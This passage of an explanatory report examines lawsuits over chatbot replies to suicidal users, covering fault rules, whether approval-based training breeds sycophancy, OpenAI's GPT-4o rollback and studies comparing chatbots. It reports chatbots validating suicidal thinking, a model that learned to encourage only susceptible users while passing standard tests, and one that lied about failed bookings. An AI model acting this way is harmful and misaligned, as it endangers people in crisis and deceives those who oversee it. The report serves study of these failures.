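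AB 316 may not apply to every case, because California courts generally presume that a new law covers only later events unless the legislature says otherwise. Adam, Shamblin and Carrier died in 2025, before the law took effect, and Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after it did. This may matter little in practice, because OpenAI's published answer to the Raines blames Adam's conduct and not the chatbot's independence.

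### Dividing the fault

Under California's rule of pure comparative fault, the user's share of the fault reduces the award but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a jury values a family's losses at $10 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the user and 60% to the company. The family would recover $6 million. If the user's share were 90%, the family would still recover $1 million. The state's supreme court adopted this rule for negligence in 1975 and extended it to strict liability in 1978.

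If the jury instead found that the misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the death, the family would recover nothing rather than $6 million. This difference explains why OpenAI pleads both that Adam's misuse was unforeseeable and that it caused the harm "in whole or in part". Even if the complete defense fails, showing that the misuse was a partial cause could save OpenAI a large sum.

The calculation is more complicated if a second company is also at fault. Suppose the user is 40% at fault, the chatbot company 45% and the second company 15%. Of the $10 million, $4 million is for financial losses and $6 million is for non-financial losses, such as lost companionship. Under current California rules, the chatbot company could have to pay all of the recoverable financial losses, which are $2.4 million after the user's 40% is subtracted. For the non-financial losses, it would owe only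 its own 45%, or $2.7 million. The family could collect up to $5.1 million from it and would have to collect the remaining $900,000 from the second company. Different rules can apply when two companies helped to sell the same defective product.

A parent's fault can also reduce the award to that parent, so the disagreement over whether Adam's family missed his signals could affect how much his parents receive. But jurors don't have to accept the percentages of fault a company proposes, and they judge a child by what a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience would do. Forty per cent might be plausible for an adult who lied repeatedly but very high for a distressed 14-year-old.

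Some courts have gone further and refused to count the victim's conduct at all. In 1988, the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Cowan v. Doering* that a hospital couldn't blame a suicidal patient for the self-destructive act it had a duty to prevent. The families could ask a California court to apply the same reasoning to a chatbot, but they would first have to establish that OpenAI had a comparable duty, and *Nally* makes that difficult.

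### When a person gives the encouragement

Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide in Massachusetts in 2014. He was 18 and had attempted suicide before. Carter at first urged him to get help but later pressed him by text message to go through with his plan. On the night he died, he stopped partway through the attempt, and she told him by phone to continue.

A judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 in *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Roy's hesitation was central to the case. The trial judge reasoned that Roy broke the chain of his own actions when he stopped, and that Carter's instruction then helped to cause his death. She also knew he was in danger and didn't call anyone. The appeal court rejected her free speech defence because she had used her words to commit the crime.

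*Carter* shows that a court can hold one person responsible for another's suicide even if the person who died was already suicidal and carried out the final act. It also shows why the reply to a moment of doubt can matter more than months of earlier messages. Sewell Setzer allegedly told a chatbot character that he had doubts, and it replied that they were no reason not to go through with it.

The comparison with Carter's case is limited because a chatbot has no criminal state of mind in law. Prosecutors had to prove that Carter acted recklessly, and they could use her messages to friends as evidence of what she knew. In a chatbot case, they would have to prove what people at the company knew about the risk. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, but a company that trained a model badly has not necessarily done any of those deliberately. Families in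 a civil suit have an easier task because they can win by proving negligence or a defect on the balance of probabilities.

Other states also protect speech that encourages suicide more than Massachusetts does. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court heard the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, who had posed online as a depressed nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide because it violated free speech, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide. Under that reasoning, the practical help ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam would be harder to defend than its remark that his timing made "complete sense".

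## Does training on user approval teach chatbots to validate suicidal thinking?

ChatGPT allegedly told Adam Raine that the timing of his planned death made "complete sense". OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by rewarding replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Experiments show this fairly clearly for factual errors and everyday opinions, but there is much less evidence that it explains what chatbots have told suicidal people.

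### How approval gets into a chatbot

The raters a company hires to compare its model's replies follow written guidelines and usually judge other people's conversations, so their choices reflect a stranger's view of what makes a good reply.

Companies can also train on users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. These clicks cost almost nothing to collect, but relying on them leaves a person in distress to judge whether a reply was good for them.

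A company that never trains on users' reactions may still use them to choose between versions of a model. It gives each version to a sample of users and releases the one they rate more highly or return to more often. Users' reactions then affect which model everyone gets, even though they were never used to reward individual replies.

Written instructions on tone work less directly. A company may tell its raters to prefer warm replies, or tell the chatbot to be warm through hidden instructions that come before each conversation. It might do this because users like warmth or because clinicians recommend it, and the chatbot could sound the same either way.

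### From a preference to a probability

To train on comparisons, a developer usually first fits a reward model, a program that gives every reply a score. In the standard version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two replies have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one scores 0.5 higher, the chance of choosing it is about 62%. The developer knows which replies raters chose and infers the scores from those choices. If raters pick the more validating of two replies 62 times in 100, the reward model learns to score it about half a point higher.

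The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as. The training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is a number called β (beta) multiplied by a measure of how much the probabilities have changed. A small β makes change cheap. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best possible result under this rule:

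new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and it is used here because the new probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. Some developers aim for the same result without a separate reward model, training directly on the pairs with the method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

Suppose that 20% of a model's replies to a certain message are validating, and that each of these earns 0.5 more reward than the others. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a validating reply by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 1.85, so a fairly mild preference among raters increases the share of validating replies from 20% to about 65%.

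The result depends heavily on β and on how common the reply was to begin with. The table keeps the reward gap at 0.5.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share that began at 20% | Share that began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% | 60% |

The last column is closer to the suicide cases, because a safety-trained model should rarely endorse a wish to die. At a β of 0.25, such replies would still be uncommon after training on user approval, but someone who sent 100 despairing messages could expect about seven instead of one.

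Therapists routinely validate feelings, and doing so isn't harmful in itself. But a reward model may not distinguish "it makes sense that you're exhausted" from "it makes sense to give up", because both sound kind and a hurried rater might reward both.

Real training also uses more than one reward. If a safety score subtracts one point from any reply that endorses giving up, the gap of +0.5 becomes −0.5, and a 20% share falls to about 3%. Whether a model trained on approval becomes sycophantic therefore depends on what else the developer rewards and how heavily.

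### How often do rewards favour agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. If the training is light, this happens when agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

Even if raters usually prefer agreement, the learned reward may not favour it, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. For example, 60% of raters might choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one in nine of ten equally common comparisons, but only 1% in the tenth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the one strong rejection would outweigh the nine mild preferences, and the reward would slightly favour correction. Raters who firmly reject any endorsement of suicide could therefore keep a model from learning to favour agreement, even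 if they like agreement elsewhere.

Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the chatbot agree with the user more often. On the rest, it made the chatbot agree less often.

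These reward models favoured correction on most questions but did the opposite on a large minority. They weren't the reward models that OpenAI or Character.AI uses, and a factual question has a right answer to check against, while an expression of hopelessness usually doesn't.

Myra Cheng and colleagues have studied a related behavior, social sycophancy, meaning excessive support for a user's actions or self-image. They reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic replies about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants still rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

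One would expect that pattern if training on approval rewards replies that are bad for the user. But someone who has quarrelled with a friend usually wants to hear that they were right, while a person in a suicidal crisis may hope that somebody will disagree. It isn't obvious which reply an ambivalent person would approve of.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which user approval appears to have changed a widely used model. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

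The update combined several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the earlier example, this would be like reducing the safety penalty while keeping the bonus for validation. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. It also said the memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse.

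User approval then influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. The company later called this "the wrong call". In its first post about the episode, quoted on OpenAI's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

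A small trial of a new chatbot version is a poor way to detect harm to suicidal users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users discuss suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 15 people in a trial of 10,000. The new version could be worse for all 15 and barely change the average rating.

OpenAI also said it tested its models' answers to questions about suicide before release. Those tests did not prevent the release of this update, perhaps because a model can refuse to give instructions for suicide and still agree that a person's life is hopeless.

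The update cannot explain Adam Raine's conversations, because he died two weeks before OpenAI released it. The company later went back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced. Unless there was another update in between, Adam was using that version when he died. If sycophancy contributed to his death, it was GPT-4o's ordinary level, before the update raised it to one that OpenAI found unacceptable.

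When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The complaints show that people can strongly approve of a model that its developer considers less safe, although users may have missed GPT-4o's writing style as much as its tendency to agree with them.

### Training on what users do

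OpenAI's account doesn't show what would happen if users' reactions were the main reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an already safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. Another language model played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

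In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or becoming violent. Some users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It told the groups apart by background details that made the susceptible users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the text did not say that they were gullible.

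Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this chatbot from the original. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by adding safety examples, but this did little, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but it backfired in a separate task about booking tickets, where the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began persuading users not to book.

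These results are a serious warning about training on user approval, but the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful responses. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but it doesn't measure how often real people give it. The therapy problems they describe do not include suicide. ChatGPT's memory could supply similar clues about who is vulnerable, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT learned to use them this way.

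Evidence about engagement from real users comes from Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built a reward model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. Chai's software then generated several replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest score.

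Using a reward model to choose among several candidate replies can change what users see without changing the chatbot's own model. If 20% of the chatbot's replies are validating and the reward model always scores them highest, users will see a validating reply 59% of the time when it chooses among four candidates. In tests with groups of 10,000 new users, Irvine and colleagues found that their method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

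Chai measured engagement, not well-being, and didn't report whether the higher-scoring replies were more validating. A long conversation may mean that the user found comfort, but Chai's simplest rule would also count every message from someone who kept writing about suicide all night as a success.

### Warmth without ratings

A model can also become more sycophantic without being trained on user approval. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote thousands of chatbot replies in a warmer tone while keeping their content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate them. They then asked the models questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories.

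The warm models' error rates averaged about 7 percentage points higher than those of the originals. When users said they were sad, the gap was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without any personal remarks. Warm models were also more likely to accept a false belief the user had stated. When the researchers trained two of the models to sound cold instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the training process itself didn't cause the extra errors. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

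Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test messages about suicide, but their experiment is one of the more relevant ones because a sad person who states a false belief resembles someone in crisis who writes that nobody would miss them. Warmth might therefore help explain why ChatGPT agreed with Adam's reasoning. It is a weaker explanation for the practical information ChatGPT allegedly gave him, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

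### The changes to OpenAI's rules

Adam's parents argue that OpenAI deliberately chose engagement over safety when it wrote the model's rules. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of their amended complaint, alleges that the company removed suicide safeguards twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. The rules support only part of that account.

The earliest set of instructions dates from July 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that it required ChatGPT to decline inappropriate requests. According to the family, it called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" for self-harm.

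OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), published five days before GPT-4o came out, said that the model should let people with mental health problems feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources, and that it should not "change or quit the conversation". The family calls this last instruction the primary directive and the ban on encouraging self-harm secondary. The document instead ranks the ban higher, because it is a rule that users can't override, whereas staying in the conversation is only a default.

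The publication date is also weak evidence of when ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI said it had not yet used the Spec in that form, although parts came from its existing training guidelines. The company also says it has trained its models to guide people towards help since early 2023. If so, it was training them to do more than refuse well before May 2024.

The revised Spec (OpenAI, 2025) kept the ban in nearly the same words, although the family says that this February 2025 revision downgraded it to an instruction to take care in risky situations. That instruction is the heading under which the ban appears. Under the ban, the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and neither users nor outside developers can override this. In the example beneath it, the model refuses a request for information about methods.

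The parents have a better argument about the rule on continuing the conversation. OpenAI's revision changed it from saying the chatbot "should not" change or quit the conversation to saying it "should never" do so. OpenAI also gave examples of replies that would break the rules, including one that changes the subject because the topic is uncomfortable and one that offers only a hotline number and a statement that the chatbot isn't a therapist.

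The two instructions can be reconciled in at least some cases, contrary to the summary's claim that this is impossible. In one of the Spec's examples, the model refuses to give dangerous information, provides a crisis line and offers to keep listening. The instructions are harder to reconcile in a conversation that continues for months. The passages on self-harm and mental health give no guidance on what the model should do if the person keeps turning down help, and they rule out ending the conversation.

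The family also describes OpenAI's approach as acknowledging emotion, offering reassurance and continuing to engage. This description omits the Spec's warnings against unrealistic reassurance and normalising harmful behaviour. If ChatGPT told Adam that his timing made sense, it broke these rules.

OpenAI gave different reasons for the revision. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024, updated February 2025) says the new version supports customisation and intellectual freedom while keeping safeguards against real harm. The mental health passages don't mention engagement, though a company would be unlikely to publish that motive. Internal messages from the people who wrote the passages would be much better evidence.

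There are also good clinical reasons not to end the conversation, since feeling dismissed can strengthen a person's urge to die. The evidence for this is mostly about responses from people rather than chatbots, so it can't show how long a chatbot should keep talking. But it shows that a rule against ending the conversation can have a purpose other than keeping users engaged.

*News Alert* cites the growth in Adam's use as evidence that the February change worked as intended. It says 1.6% of his chats contained self-harm language in January, 11% in March and 17% in April, when he was having about 300 chats a day. That would be about 50 such chats a day, far more than the roughly 20 messages a week that OpenAI's classifier allegedly flagged, so the two counts must use different definitions.

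The rising share suggests that the conversations grew darker as well as more frequent. But Adam's condition may have been worsening for other reasons, and one person's records can't separate that from the effect of a new rule. The alleged answers about methods also began in January, before the revision.

### Fiction, tone and length

Some harmful replies may have little to do with training on user approval. Language models learn from novels and scripts in which characters despair, say goodbye and die, and a model can continue such a scene because that is how the story usually goes. This plausibly explains Sewell Setzer's last exchange, in which the chatbot stayed within a love story. It fits Adam's last conversation less well, because he didn't present that one as fiction.

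The effects of training on fiction and training for engagement can also be hard to separate. Irvine and colleagues trained Chai's base model on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. If a model trained this way answers a suicidal user like a character in a tragedy, it is imitating fiction, but the company chose that fiction to keep users interested.

Models also match the user's tone. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) reproduces an exchange published by CNN in which a user wrote a farewell in lower case. ChatGPT answered in lower case too, called him "brother" and compared him to a poet. A program that continues text would tend to match the preceding style. Raters may also have rewarded matching, since most people like to feel understood.

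Long conversations could make both problems worse. As a chat grows, the company's instructions make up less of the text the model works from, while the user's despair and the chatbot's earlier replies make up more. If those replies were agreeable, agreement becomes the pattern for the model to continue. OpenAI now says it trains ChatGPT to connect warning signs that emerge across a conversation. Length helps explain why replies get worse, but not why they become more agreeable rather than, say, irrelevant.

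These explanations lead to different predictions. If tone is responsible, the same message in flat, formal language should get a safer reply. If the conversation's length is responsible, its last message should get a safer reply in a new chat. If imitation of fiction is responsible, removing the story should make the reply safer. If approval is responsible, a model trained without users' ratings should reply more safely to the same transcript than an otherwise identical model trained with them.

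### Evidence about suicidal users

Chia and colleagues did test models on messages from people in crisis. They adjusted the internal activity of three open models to bring out habits of bad emotional support. They call this "steering", but the user plays no part in it. According to a language model used as a grader, the altered models gave more harmful replies than the originals to about 2,000 mental health messages, including messages about suicide.

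This shows that a model can produce harmful support without a user tricking it. But the researchers deliberately brought out the behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether training on approval would also produce it. They also tested 112 longer exchanges, 26 of which involved suicidal thoughts. They made these by splitting users' messages into single sentences, so the chatbot's replies couldn't affect what the user wrote next. That influence may have mattered most in the real cases.

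OpenAI later worked with clinicians, and its model's scores on the company's own tests about suicide improved, which suggests that ratings can also make a model safer. A clinician may mark down a comforting reply that an exhausted user would have liked. But OpenAI also changed other things between the two versions, so the improvement doesn't show that user approval caused the earlier failures.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same safety data, reward only one for user approval, and compare their replies to the same suicidal conversations. None of the studies described here included this test. OpenAI could run an approximate version of it with GPT-4o if it kept the versions from before and after the April update, which added the thumbs-up reward but also changed several other things.

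## Does the harmful behaviour come from the user or from the model?

To find out whether a model contributed to a harmful reply, one has to know how it tends to respond to similar messages and whether other models respond the same way. Knowing that a user prompted the reply is not enough to tell, because users prompt harmless replies too.

### Triggers and dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is fragile, for example, meaning it tends to break when something strikes it. A fragile glass can sit intact in a cupboard for years, and it is still fragile even though it breaks only when something else, such as a spoon, hits it.

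What the user wrote still matters. If the user pushes so hard that any model would produce harmful replies, we learn very little about this particular model. If the user's messages are ordinary and other models respond to them safely, the fault is in the model. Knowing only that the user prompted the behaviour therefore does little to settle where it came from.

A chatbot can respond differently each time it receives the same message, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Its tendency to give a harmful reply is therefore a rate. A single transcript containing a harmful reply could come from a model that gives that reply to the same message once in 10,000 tries or from one that gives it half the time.

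The user and the model can also combine so that neither has a separate share of the result. Suppose two models give harmful replies at these invented rates:

| | User mentions despair | User mentions despair and keeps refusing help |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1% | 2% |
| **Model B** | 1% | 40% |

Model B tends to give way when users refuse help, while Model A doesn't. Most of Model B's harmful replies would not have happened if users had accepted help, but Model A's users refuse help too, and its replies barely change. Someone who gets a harmful reply from Model B after refusing help would probably not have got it if they had accepted help or used Model A. Both the refusal and the model were necessary, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 60% of the reply to one of them.

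Researchers can fill in such a table with real numbers by keeping the user's words the same and changing the model, or by keeping the model and changing the user. They use simulated users because it would be unethical to expose people in crisis to replies that might harm them.

### The same user, different models

For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 chatbots from eight companies the same script in September 2026. The simulated user opened with one of 15 disclosures of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". After a reply with no referral, or after ten refusals, the user changed the subject to medieval history. Each chatbot had 150 of these conversations,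 for a total of 2,550.

The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, so a test of only that reply would have found almost no difference between them. They differed widely once the user refused the recommendation. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended help after the tenth refusal.

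What the user disclosed made much less difference than which chatbot they used. On average, chatbots sustained 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intention to act than when they had expressed a passive wish to be dead. Comparing this difference with the gap between the most and least persistent of the 17 chatbots exaggerates the contrast, because those two extremes will always be further apart than two averages across all the chatbots. Even so, Nepal and colleagues conclude that persistence depended much more on the chatbot than on the severity of the disclosure.

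A chatbot that stops recommending a crisis line hasn't necessarily said anything harmful. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referrals, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. The audit moved on as soon as a reply lacked a referral, so it can't show what these chatbots would have done if the user had kept talking about suicide.

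One of its findings does resemble the allegations in the lawsuits. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT similarly proposed making its conversation with him the first place where someone saw him.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, looked for harmful replies rather than missing referrals. The team, mostly from a Singapore government agency, tested products the public uses, including two companion apps. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly person, who either had suicidal thoughts or had begun planning suicide. Each of the 960 conversations lasted 20 turns. A grading model then flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, minimising the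 danger or drawing the user away from other people.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |

The three Character.AI characters used the same underlying model, and their results are similar even though a friend, a bully and a therapist need very different character definitions. This suggests the model or the app contributed more to the harm than the definitions did, although three characters are too few to be sure. Grok's result shows that a general assistant can do as badly as a companion app, even though Grok fully recognised the user's risk in 85% of its conversations.

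The move from suicidal thoughts to planning lowered the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more flags from 23.3% to 10.0%, but raised Grok's from 65% to 100%. Liao and colleagues caution that the grading model may react more strongly to explicit talk of suicide. That could explain some of Grok's rise, but not GPT-5.5's improvement.

However, the simulated users wrote each message in response to the chatbot's last reply, so the products didn't all receive the same messages. An early bad reply may have led the simulated user to write something darker, which led to a worse reply. Some of the gap between products could therefore have started as a small difference that grew over 20 turns.

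In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) wrote every user message in advance, so all four models they tested received identical messages. They began with 18 reported cases of harm, including that of a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, and varied the age, gender, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios. In the suicide scenarios, a grading model rated 91.9% of GPT-5's replies as improving the situation, compared with 63.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It rated 58.7% of replies from Euryale, a model adapted by enthusiasts and widely used for role-play, as making the situation worse.

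A weakness of a fixed script is that the simulated user gets worse however good the replies are. In a real conversation, a good early reply might prevent the later messages. But because the script gives every model the same user messages, the differences between these models can't come from users pressing one of them harder.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that users' demographics explain 3.1% of the variation in how safe the replies were, and "system-level factors" explain 96.1%. The system-level factors include the type of harm and the stage of the crisis, which describe the user's situation, so the 96.1% doesn't show that the model is almost entirely responsible. Age, gender and income mattered little, but the user's words may still have mattered.

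### The same model, different users

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's behaviour instead. It simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17, based on 106 situations written by clinicians. When a chatbot set a limit, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting the limit or using emotional pressure to keep asking. The copies were identical up to that point, so later differences between them could be attributed to the teenager's response or to chance.

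Pushback made several kinds of failure more common. The failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for diagnosing a mental health condition and 9.7 for advice about medication, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. A teenager's reaction can therefore make a chatbot less likely to keep to these limits, but none of them concerns suicide, so the figures can't show that pushback makes chatbots encourage it.

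When teenagers turned down outside help, chatbots failed to discourage emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often, but failures across all the criteria rose only from 19.9% to 23.7%. The differences between chatbots were much larger, with overall failure rates ranging from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those rates are high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any copy of the conversation.

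Some failures happened without any pressure from the user. When a teenager gave only indirect signs of suicide risk, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time. These were missed warnings rather than harmful encouragement, but it would be odd to say that a teenager who dropped a hint had manipulated the chatbot.

The user's influence also depended on the chatbot's instructions. Half of the conversations began with hidden text that gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first, encourage outside support and avoid fostering dependence. With these instructions, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. The effect of declining help on emotional dependence shrank from 17.6 points to 1.6, even though the teenagers were just as unwilling to accept help. But the instructions didn't improve the response to indirect suicide risk.

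*Risk and Refusal* (2026) found an even larger effect with a small Llama model that replied to Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts. Without guidance, 49.2% of its replies were inattentive, compared with 0.7% when it had written guidance on how to respond. The posts and the model were the same, so behaviour that seems inherent to the model may partly result from instructions that its developer wrote or left out.

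Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine chatbots saved before they replied. In 6% of cases, the reasoning mentioned a risk but the chatbot skipped or delayed a step that the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. The grader marked 68% of those replies as failures. Saved reasoning may leave out some of what affects a reply, but here it is consistent with the results of the matched conversations.

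In *SAFE-Teen*, the researchers changed the teenager's behaviour at set points. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) replaced individual messages. They first ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 kinds of simulated user, each combining a vulnerability, such as depression or psychosis, with an aim, such as getting reassurance or having their distress glorified. The user, the chatbot and the particular combination of the two all affected how concerning the replies were.

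The researchers then found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. When they replaced the user's message just before it with a calmer one, the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning than its new reply to the original message. In a separate test, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply also improved, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

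This experiment supports both sides of the argument. Users' words clearly affect what a chatbot writes next, but so do the chatbot's own earlier replies, which users don't normally write. Character.AI is a partial exception, because Sewell Setzer could edit a character's messages. If one safer reply can improve the next five, one worse reply might make them worse, and the company could reasonably argue that his edits affected later messages he didn't edit. That remains a guess, because Weilnhammer and colleagues tested only safer replacements. The company would also have to show which replies he edited and when.

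### Do safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on?

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT, it said, may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows, so in this example the user only has to keep talking for the safeguards to fail.

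*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide to the subject, notes that Anthropic has also publicly described difficulty keeping its chatbots safe over a whole conversation. The guide attributes some of the weakening in safeguards to users who slowly persuade a model to bypass its rules. That is a different explanation, and the difference matters because a company has a better case against a user who spent hours wearing down a safeguard than against one who kept talking out of loneliness.

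Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are harmful throughout a conversation. A user would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply in ten replies, and about a 95% chance in 300. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers have to show that later replies are worse on average than earlier ones.

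Weilnhammer and colleagues found that scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, quickly for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. But they had told the simulated users to look for ways to make the chatbot fail, so the later messages were probably also harder to answer well. Their results can't separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of a more difficult user.

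Cheng, Kang and colleagues come closer to separating the user's influence from the model's in *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026). They gave three chatbots the same 50 simulated patients in two versions. In one version, the patient followed a planned path from everyday worries to harder topics, whatever the chatbot wrote. In the other, the patient studied each reply for a weak point and pressed on it. Within 20 turns, the chatbots broke their limits about equally often in both versions, but this took an average of 4.64 turns when the patient looked for weak points and 9.21 when the patient followed the planned path.

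Deliberate probing therefore had much more effect on when the chatbots failed than on whether they failed. The most common failure was an absolute promise, such as telling patients they would definitely be fine, so this finding may not hold for replies that encourage suicide. But it casts some doubt on the idea that only determined users can get past a chatbot's limits.

Children's curiosity can have a similar effect. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) simulated 7- to 11-year-olds who asked innocent follow-up questions. The quality of the replies fell by up to 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

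Other findings give reason not to blame length alone. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) calls the evidence on the effect of length scant. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that as signs of risk built up in a conversation, chatbots became less likely to invite the user to keep talking. A long conversation can therefore make a chatbot withdraw as well as give in. Sudden withdrawal may also hurt someone in crisis, but the families allege something very different.

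OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes for cases where risk emerges over time. Both are the company's own accounts. The independent simulations in this report mostly stopped at around 20 exchanges, so they can't show what happens after seven months, the length of time Adam Raine used ChatGPT.

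### How much can simulated users show?

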